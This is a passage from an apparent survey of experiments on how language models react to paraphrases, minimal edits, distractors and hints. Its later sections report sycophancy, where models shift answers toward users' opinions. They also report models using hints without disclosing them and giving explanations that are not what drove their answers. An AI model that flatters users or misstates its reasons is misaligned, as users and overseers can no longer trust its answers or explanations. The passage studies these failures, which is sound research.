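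Rewording an instruction is riskier still. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, three small models were given the same pairs of sentences under four different instructions and judged how the sentences in each pair were related. One instruction was neutral, and the others drew attention to agreement, contradiction or missing information. According to the paper, instructions like these change what kind of task the model infers it has been given. A model that finds more contradictions after being asked to look for them is following the instruction, so a tester who treated the four versions as paraphrases would mistake this for a defect.

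### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Results for recent models are more mixed than the early figures suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four, and the same five models averaged 86 per cent under a stricter rule that required a model to answer all four questions correctly on four tries each.

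That drop combines the effect of wording with other effects. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. A question about different objects has different content, so many of the variants are not rewordings.

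The stricter rule also demands 16 correct answers, and random slips alone would make that hard. If a model had a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would complete a family with probability

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

The leading models scored well above 61 per cent, so their mistakes cluster in certain families rather than falling at random. But a model could score 86 per cent on this measure without reacting to wording at all.

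Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on questions that models tend to get wrong. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The exam is good evidence that the best models of late 2026 are still unreliable on some easy questions, but poor evidence about what happens when a manager rewords a written request.

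ProtectionBench addresses that question more directly, because its 262 rewordings were checked and contain no pictures. In every scene, a person or animal was in little danger and an object was about to be damaged. Li and colleagues gave each version to four models, four times each, and compared how often the models chose the person or animal over the object.

| Model | Original wording | New wording | Change in points | 95% interval |
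|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero, so the study found no reliable shift. Jev's interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, which is too wide to show that its answers are stable. The intervals are wide because the prompts come from only 34 basic scenes, and prompts from the same scene tend to get similar answers. For the other three models, different judging models labelled the original and the reworded answers, which could have created or hidden a small difference. Li and colleagues say that the result covers only the rewordings they tried.

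Other tests with fixed options gave similar results. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave the same answers across all paraphrases in a set called ValueConsistency, and the ninth, Scout, did so about 90 per cent of the time. The effect of changing the order of the options varied more between models. When the researchers reversed the options in a survey question about attention to politics, the share of responses choosing one answer changed by half a percentage point or less for three models, but by about 11 points for a model from Mistral.

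The results in medicine are less reassuring. An earlier study by Hager and colleagues found that the performance of Llama 2 models on clinical cases varied by 8 to 50 per cent depending on phrasing. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 newer and older open models with their checked rewordings and compared medical models with general ones of the same family and size. Medical training made some models more consistent and others less so. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, so confidence was a poor warning sign. The paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline also changed some answers to medical exam questions.

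These studies used different models, tasks and measures from the early ones, so they can't show how much models have improved. The recent tests with careful checks found no gaps on the scale of Sclar's, but they did find smaller effects that vary a great deal with the model and the task.

### Average shifts and reversals on single items

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from what they average. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model makes a given choice on item $i$ with the original wording, and $p_i'$ the probability with the new one. A study can report the average shift or the average size of the change:

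$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i' - p_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|p_i' - p_i|$$

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average shift. Suppose the office assistant handles 80 out of 100 requests correctly. After its standard instructions are reworded, it fails on ten requests it used to handle correctly and succeeds on ten it used to get wrong. Its score is still 80 and the average shift is zero, but its behaviour has changed on a fifth of the requests.

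The best phrasing of a task usually seems to depend on the example. Sadrieh tested four models from two families and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability on single examples, and for more than 70 per cent in two of the tasks, including WiC, in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Searching for the best prompt therefore has limited benefit, because a phrasing that improves results on some examples will worsen them on others. Some training methods reduce this variability directly.

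The ProtectionBench results table gives only average shifts. A model could have switched from the dog to the painting in some scenes and from a camera to a swimmer in others, and these changes could cancel out in the average. The paper also reports how many prompts led to at least one choice of the person or animal in four runs, but those totals cover all the prompts, so they can hide reversals in the same way.

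Finding reversals takes more runs than finding an average shift. Even with the original wording, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each made both choices at least once on more than a third of the ProtectionBench prompts. Suppose a model picks the dog half the time under either wording. In two batches of four runs, the number of times it picks the dog will differ by two or more about 29 per cent of the time. Counting each of those differences as a reversal would produce many reversals in a model that doesn't react to wording. Noise also inflates the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, but is as likely to make the average shift too low as too high.

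### What invariance says about content

When a model fails a careful test of this kind, the wording affects its answers even though the meaning stays the same, but the content may affect them too. A model that changes some of its answers after a paraphrase may be following the content in most of the others, like the assistant that got only the negation backwards.

Giving the same answer to every rewording is evidence that a model isn't reacting to a particular trigger, such as the word "kept", only if the rewordings remove that trigger. In the ProtectionBench example, both versions mention a healthy adult English springer spaniel, a watercolour and steady rain. A model that always chose the dog because the prompt mentioned an animal would give the same answer to both. The rewording can rule out a reaction to sentence structure or to the order in which the dog and the painting appear, but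 not to the mention of a dog.

Similar responses can also come from a habit that has little to do with the request. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each from every model. The average similarity of a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly called it a river and less often a weaver. Paraphrases of a request also led to responses that shared whole phrases.

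Similar responses to reworded prompts don't establish that the models respond to the request behind the wording. The models probably do detect that each version is about time, but a model that produced the river metaphor whenever time came up would be just as consistent. It might produce the same metaphor for a user who asked for one that nobody has used before. The similarity scores also come from embeddings, so they could rate two responses as nearly the same when one contains a "not" that the other lacks. To find out whether a steady answer depends on the request, a tester has to change the request itself.

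## Experiments that change the meaning and keep the wording close

Paraphrase tests can't catch a model that ignores the prompt, like the assistant that always archives. Testers therefore also change as few words as they can to give the prompt a new meaning that makes the old answer wrong.

### Contrast sets, misleading instructions and wrong labels

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues made small edits to questions from ten language datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, a few new words can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. They called a question and its edited versions a contrast set. They found that models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25 per cent.

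They also counted how often a model got every question in a set right. When a set has two versions of a question and two possible answers, a model that ignores the edit gets half the questions right but never a whole set.

Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick (2022) changed the instructions given to models that were learning from a few examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some instructions were sensible, and others were irrelevant or misleading, such as asking whether the text was sports news. The models often learned about as fast with the bad instructions as with the good ones, even GPT-3, which was very large for its time. But the answers in the examples always fitted the original task, so a model could learn the task from them and disregard the instruction. The experiment showed that the instructions had little influence, but it didn't prove that the models couldn't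 have followed them.

People often put a few solved examples in a prompt before the question they want answered. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in those examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. The examples still showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them, and the models seemed to rely mostly on that.

Random answers contain no rule to follow, so even a careful reader might ignore them and rely on what the words usually mean. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) therefore reversed the answers, marking every favourable review in the examples "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but the largest ones followed the reversed rule often enough to score well below chance against the usual labels. The insensitivity that Min's team found therefore depended partly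 on model size and on the test.

### Altered false-belief stories

Psychologists use stories about mistaken characters to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it and reads the label. The correct answer is that Sam believes it contains chocolate, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99 per cent.

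*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was made transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of 95 per cent that she would believe it held chocolate. The probability was 98 per cent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket 99 per cent, although Mark had taken the cat out of it himself.

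GPT-3.5 reacted to surface form as well. An early version of Ullman's paper reported that the model also failed when a second question about the transparent bag asked what Sam loves eating. Ullman later traced that failure to an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, popcorn became the more likely answer.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. But a model can also fail an altered story because it misses one step. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) looked for that step by adding one piece of information at a time to stories about transparent containers. GPT-4 then had to choose between the food in the container and the food on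 the label.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Only that the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The last three versions are almost equally long, so length can't explain the jump to 90 per cent. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. The sentence that raised the score nearly gives away the answer, so the final score is less impressive, but it still shows that GPT-4 wasn't simply reciting the answer to the famous story.

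Newer models handle most of Ullman's changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on the same ideas, in case the models had seen the published ones in training. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini mostly gave the right answers when a character couldn't read, had been warned by a friend or had written the label. They failed almost completely when the containers in the moved-object story were transparent, and when the object was put on top of the containers instead of inside. On the ten questions about the other changes, Claude got full marks when it reasoned before answering and 70 per cent when it didn't.

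De Haan and colleagues suspect that the two hard changes require picturing the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. The wording of the stories may explain some of the failures too. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu comes back and enters the room without knowing what happened there. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room, but the new version leaves this out. A reader could reasonably take the question to be about the moment before Adu notices the flower. Each change also had only one story, so these failures are weak evidence of a general inability.

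A larger test called ParaphrasedToMi mixes stories about mistaken characters with similar ones about characters who know the truth. De Haan's team reprints results in which OpenAI's o1-preview got all the false-belief questions right but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones. A program that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100 and 0 per cent. GPT-4o did better on the true-belief questions, with 80.5 per cent against 38.5 per cent on the false-belief ones. The averages, 68 per cent for o1-preview and 59.5 per cent for GPT-4o, don't show that the two models did badly on opposite kinds of question.

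### Altered mathematics problems and riddles

Tests such as GSM-Symbolic change the names and numbers in a mathematics problem but keep the method of solving it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes versions in which the original method no longer works. In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to pick three people, 10 put them in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

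In the altered problem, the three present in a particular order. The question is how likely it is that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be the one in the middle. There are 10 choices for that person and 2 ways to order the neighbours, out of 10 × 9 × 8 ordered selections:

$$\frac{10 \times 2}{10 \times 9 \times 8} = \frac{1}{36}$$

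Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

The full test contains 279 problems, each with an easy alteration that keeps the method and a hard one that changes it. Both alterations change the answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94 per cent on the originals, 95 per cent on the easy alterations and 78 per cent on the hard ones. It could not have scored so well on the easy alterations by simply reciting old answers, because the correct answers were all new.

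The drop on the hard alterations is more difficult to interpret, because those problems are also harder mathematically. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on them matched the answer to the original problem. Counting these matches misses some memorisation, because a model can reuse the original problem's method or assumptions and still reach a new wrong answer. Huang and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors to memorisation in this broader sense, but they inspected only 20 errors, so the true share could be from about 19 to 64 per cent.

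The study also tested the models with the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped them solve some of the hard alterations but misled them on others that they had previously got right, so most models gained less than five points overall. A familiar solution can therefore mislead a model even when it comes from the prompt instead of memory. The models date from around 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do in mathematics.

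More recent models have had trouble with altered riddles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, so the riddle needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

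The models averaged 84.9 per cent on the real riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. If we score by pairs, as Gardner's team did, these averages imply that the models got both versions right somewhere between 36 and 51 per cent of the time. About nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles were answers that assumed a trick where there was none. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually gave a plain answer when that was all the riddle needed.

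None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which had helped Claude with the altered stories, so they might do considerably better if they reasoned first. Newer models have also since overtaken them.

### Negation, belief and knowledge

In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed that the language models of the time often completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word, "fly". *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* lists several other studies from that period in which models handled negation poorly.

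Recent models do much better on simple cases. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether various remarks made sense. Overall, the models accepted remarks like "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" far more readily than remarks like "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

Replacing "knows" with "believes" is a subtler change. If James knows that the gate is closed, then it is closed, but he can believe that it is closed and be wrong. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built a set of 13,000 questions about this difference and found that models didn't reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth. The models had even more trouble when a user stated a belief and then asked, in effect, "Do I believe this?" The answer is always yes, whether or not the belief is true, but fifteen models averaged 92.1 per cent accuracy when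 it was true and 54.4 per cent when it was false. They did much better with someone else's false beliefs, so they could separate a belief from the facts in at least some cases.

The 2025 journal version of the study covered 24 models. The most recent models were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones but still had difficulty with sentences beginning "I believe that", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*.

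Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the question with 18 ways of expressing a belief and ten open models. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was lower for true claims (54 per cent) than for false ones (69 per cent). Both results make sense if the models were checking the claim instead of answering the question. If the claim was true, a model would then be more likely to say, correctly, that the user remembers it, and, wrongly, that the user does not doubt it.

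Another experiment supports this explanation. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims was 48 per cent. It fell to 37 per cent with an instruction to check the facts and rose to 81 per cent with an instruction not to. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models had the ability but misidentified the task.

However, the correct answer in their test is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. The instruction not to check facts may have made the models follow the user's statement more closely, or only made them say "yes" more often. To tell these apart, a tester could add questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe that the gate is closed. Do I doubt that it is closed?"

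Verbs of belief can also act as trigger words. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave small open models stories in which somebody moves an object, and compared how they completed "Dave thinks the book is in the" and "Dave looks for the book in the". The verb "thinks" made the models more likely to name the old location, even when Dave had watched the move. In the largest model tested, Olmo2 13B, the verb affected the answer even when the question was about the person who had moved the object. "Thinks" is often evidence that somebody is wrong, but it should make no difference here, because a person who has just moved a book knows where it is.

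### Memory, charity or missing competence

When a model gives the old answer to an altered question, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have memorised the answer to the familiar version. It may have treated the change as a typing mistake and answered the question the user seemed to mean. Or it may lack an ability that the new question requires. The second explanation is the most favourable to the model, because guessing what somebody meant to write is a way of responding to content.

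A typing mistake is plausible in the cowboy riddle, where one weekday replaces another and people often misquote riddles. It is much less plausible in the popcorn story, because a writer is unlikely to say by accident that a bag is transparent and that people can see what is inside. In Pi's experiment, GPT-4 did no better when the story added that anyone could see into the container, which made the change unmistakable.

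Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that familiarity causes some of the errors. It doesn't show whether the models repeated memorised answers or read the altered riddles charitably, as misquotations, because both depend on familiarity with the original.

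Three additional tests would help to distinguish the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Additional test | Memorised answer | Suspected typing mistake | Missing competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task in an unfamiliar setting | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The altered question, with a note that the wording is intended | May still fail | Succeeds | Fails |
| The altered question, with the difficult step spelled out | May still fail | May succeed | Succeeds |

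Each test needs a control. A note about the wording might work only because it makes the model read more carefully, so the tester should compare it with an equally long note about something else. Pi's team used this kind of control when they had the character recognise the label instead of the contents. The tester should also add the note to the unaltered riddles, because a model that responded to it by taking everything literally would solve the altered cowboy riddle but fail the real one.

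Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable. In one of the stories by de Haan's team, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without extended reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. The change suggests it already had the necessary ability, but its reply began "You're right to question this!", so it may have taken the question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

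A more thorough design keeps one template and varies all the relevant content. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts about a man choosing between two containers of fruit, covering all 243 combinations of what he believed, what he liked and what the containers held. A matching set of prompts is about choosing between two films. GPT-4o's predictions in one setting had no consistent relation to its predictions in the other. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, since neither setting is a famous puzzle.

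Models can also rely on memory and still be sensitive to content. Zheng's team studied a kind of remark that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sounds absurd although both halves could be true. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When the researchers changed the situation in this way but kept the remark the same, 12 models with reasoning switched on accepted it 53 percentage points more often, compared with 6 points for an ordinary remark. Rewording the remark did not make them accept it more often. The models therefore responded to the situation as they should, but some mentioned Moore by name in most of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a learned rule about such sentences without working out what the speaker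 believed.

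## Experiments that add irrelevant cues

Unlike altered riddles and stories, which change something that matters, other experiments leave the task as it is and add something that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model's answer changes anyway, the addition has influenced it.

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to delete any old reports that the company no longer needs. The manager might mention that the reports are in blue folders, which is an idle detail, or that a colleague would keep them all, which is a hint. A report's length is a correlate, a feature that often accompanies the relevant fact and can be used in its place. Long reports are often important, so an assistant could keep them without checking whether the company needs them.

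One defence of models that react to such cues is that the cues are seldom strictly irrelevant. People usually mention things because they matter, so a reader may wonder why the manager brought up the folders. A colleague's opinion and a report's length are both evidence about what the company needs. This argument extends the idea of information leakage from how people word things to what they choose to mention. It also justifies only those changes in a model's answer that match the direction and strength of the evidence.

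### Idle details in problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, such as somebody's shoe size, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. They had picked easy problems, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95 per cent of them when it worked step by step. With an extra sentence, its accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent. It solved only 6 per cent of the problems correctly with every sentence tried, though this is a strict standard, since there were about 40 per problem.

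Sentences on the same topic as the problem did more harm than unrelated ones. Accuracy was 63 per cent with the former and 81 per cent with the latter. This fits the defence, because a sentence on the same topic is more likely to be relevant. But when the researchers told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", accuracy rose only to 77.8 per cent, which recovers about a quarter of the loss. This instruction should have removed most of the harm if the model had used the extra sentence only because writers usually include details for a reason. Taking the most common of 20 answers helped more, raising accuracy to 88 per cent.

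In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant clauses that seem to belong in the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has, and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent for GPT-4o and from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent for o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering.

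The defence works better for some of these problems than for others. In one, a customer buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The "if" makes the donation look like part of the question, so leaving out the donated items is an understandable mistake. The kiwi problem is less ambiguous because small kiwis still count as kiwis, even though the word "but" suggests that they are different somehow.

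A third problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10 per cent off and answered $261.90. Assuming that the writer mentioned last year's prices for a reason can't explain this mistake, because Liam pays current prices whatever the reason.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. They also suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. A model could learn from such problems to use every number it is given, which works for school exercises but not for everyday requests. Most models did no better even after the researchers showed them eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

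*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that distractors affected both the steps that models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. The defence can explain why a model uses an extra number, but not why it then adds up wrongly. Reasoning before answering reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors in Bengali problems lowered ordinary models' scores by up to 40.7 percentage points and reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points. The reasoning models also produced about five times as much text.

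Extra material can even help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the top continuations were "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, the top continuations were words related to Spanish. The added sentence shows what sort of answer the writer wants, even though it contains no information about Argentina.

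### Cats, documents and the problem of noise

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. In their method, CatAttack, GPT-4o revised each problem until DeepSeek V3 got it wrong, up to a limit of 20 revisions. This succeeded for 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the revised problems also misled the stronger DeepSeek R1. People checked the revisions that misled R1 and found that only 60 per cent kept the original meaning. The researchers then picked three general sentences, including "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and tested them on 225 problems.

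R1 normally got 1.5 per cent of these problems wrong. At least one of the three sentences led it to a wrong answer 4.5 per cent of the time, which the paper presents as a threefold increase. But three sentences also give a model three chances to slip. If the sentences had no effect and the slips were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

The same calculation gives about 8.2 per cent for a smaller model in the study, and the paper reports 8.0. Slips tend to recur on the same hard problems, so noise alone would probably produce somewhat less than 8.2 per cent, and a small real effect is possible. The results for each sentence are consistent with this. Two of the sentences raised R1's error rate to 1.7 and 2.0 times its normal level. The cat sentence appears to have had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles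 the chance of a wrong answer.

The most effective of the three sentences was "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which is a hint about the answer rather than an irrelevant detail. The paper's example of this sentence also lists 160 pounds as the model's mistake, but that is the correct solution to the problem as printed.

Longer additions have clearer effects. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took tasks from eleven tests and added either a random document, a random chat history or a text written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the random document, 62.5 with the chat history and 48.0 with the text resembling the question. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores.

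The size of the drop also depended on the task. With the look-alike text, Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but from 84 to 33 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Part of the second drop is excusable, because a model that has to answer from the documents it receives has some reason to treat a plausible document as a source, though not a random one.

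Adding one irrelevant sentence now seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on average. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with extended reasoning switched off. One version of each question added only a sentence stating that the question came from an evaluation set. If we count unreadable answers as wrong, accuracy was 49.2 per cent without the sentence and about 47.2 per cent with it. This is a milder test than the kiwi problem because the added sentence contains no number that a model could mistakenly use.

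### Hints and other people's opinions

Pres and colleagues describe how Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested models for sycophancy by varying only the user's stated opinion. Models gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they liked it, and their answers to factual questions shifted toward the user's stated belief. Sycophancy has also affected widely used products, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it was too eager to please.

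A user's opinion is better evidence in the factual test than in the feedback test. A user saying that the capital of Australia is Canberra is some evidence that it is, but a user liking their own essay is hardly evidence that its argument is sound. The model might reasonably phrase its criticism more gently, but its verdict on the argument should stay the same. The defence therefore justifies some shifts on factual questions but very few in feedback.

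Ravikiran and Vohra tested factual hints more closely. They picked one wrong option for each question and told the models, in separate runs, that different sources had chosen it. They counted how often a model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. Across the four models, "A subject expert chose option X" caused a switch in 41.1 per cent of cases, and "Most people who saw this question chose option X" in 12.5 per cent. This difference could reflect a sensible reading of the hint, since experts should do better than a crowd on hard exam questions like these.

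We can work out when a reader should follow such a hint. Suppose the reader is confident in their own answer to degree $c$ and thinks the other options equally likely. The source is right with probability $r$, and when it is wrong it picks any of the wrong options at random. If the source picks a different answer from the reader's, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{source's answer is right})}{P(\text{reader's answer is right})} = \frac{r\,(1-c)}{c\,(1-r)}$$

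This exceeds 1 exactly when $r$ is greater than $c$, so the reader should switch if the source's reliability exceeds their own confidence. Someone who is 60 per cent sure should follow a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, since the odds are six to one in its favour, and ignore one that is right 20 per cent of the time, since the odds are six to one against it.

Ravikiran and Vohra included hints that stated the source's reliability. The table shows how often each model switched from its correct answer to the wrong option in the hint.

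| Model | Subject expert | Source right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma behaves much as the formula recommends, and Claude does to a lesser degree. Their switches look like mistakes only because the experimenters knew that the source was wrong. Qwen follows a source that is usually wrong as often as one that is usually right, so it is reacting to the presence of a hint, not to the quality of the evidence. GPT-5.4 mostly keeps its answer whatever the number. That would be reasonable if it were very sure of its correct answers, but the study didn't measure confidence.

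All four models followed an unnamed expert more often than a source that was right 90 per cent of the time. This makes sense only if they treated experts as right more than 90 per cent of the time. The small percentages are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after an idle sentence. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so a reply couldn't include a question about who the expert was.

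### Influences that a model does not mention

A model that follows a hint can say so, for example by writing that it would have chosen B but deferred to the expert, but often it doesn't. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models solved multiple-choice examples in which the right option was always A. The models often chose A for the next question too, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often used the hints they were given without acknowledging them in their written reasoning.

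Such omissions matter because the stated reasons are not what led to the output. If the assistant keeps the reports because a colleague's opinion swayed it, but writes that the tax rules require it, the manager may check the rules, agree and approve the decision. If the colleague had favoured deletion, the assistant might have found reasons for that instead. Since the decision didn't depend on the tax rules, nobody can use the explanation to predict what the assistant will do when those rules change.

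Even if a hint such as an expert's opinion is a good reason for an answer, the model's explanation should mention it. Leaving it out can make weak evidence look stronger, because a user who suggests an answer and gets the same one back may think the model reached it independently.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how often eleven leading models disclose in their final answers that a user's suggestion influenced them. Each question came with a suggestion, and the models ended each answer with a line stating what they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of those four runs.

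Nine of the eleven models credited the user's suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference, so a user could learn very little from its acknowledgements. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55 per cent of the influential suggestions and 23 per cent of the others. It was therefore right in 55 per cent of the first kind of case and 77 per cent of the second, an average of 66 per cent. A model that always or never credited the user would average 50 per cent.

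Random variation in a model's answers could explain some of the apparent omissions. If a model gives a certain answer 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the user suggests it, the suggestion would still count as influential in about 20 per cent of cases under the study's rule. A model that truthfully denied relying on the user in those cases would be marked wrong. But human checkers questioned only 8 of 100 labels, so this variation probably explains a minority of the omissions.

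A model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning without telling the user about it. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning. It scored 74 per cent for acknowledging them there and 50 per cent for doing so in its final answer. Training the final answer directly raised the final-answer score to 86 per cent.

### Cues that stand in for the relevant fact

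A model can also have the relevant fact but rely on something else. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters comparison questions, such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the figures being compared, such as each river's length. The models' figures usually ranked the pairs more accurately than their direct answers did, so many of the wrong choices didn't come from missing knowledge.

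The researchers examined three possible shortcuts: how famous each thing is, which one the question names first, and how closely its name is associated with words like "longest". These often go together, since Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each shortcut pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the others and of the model's own figures. For each feature $F$ they calculated

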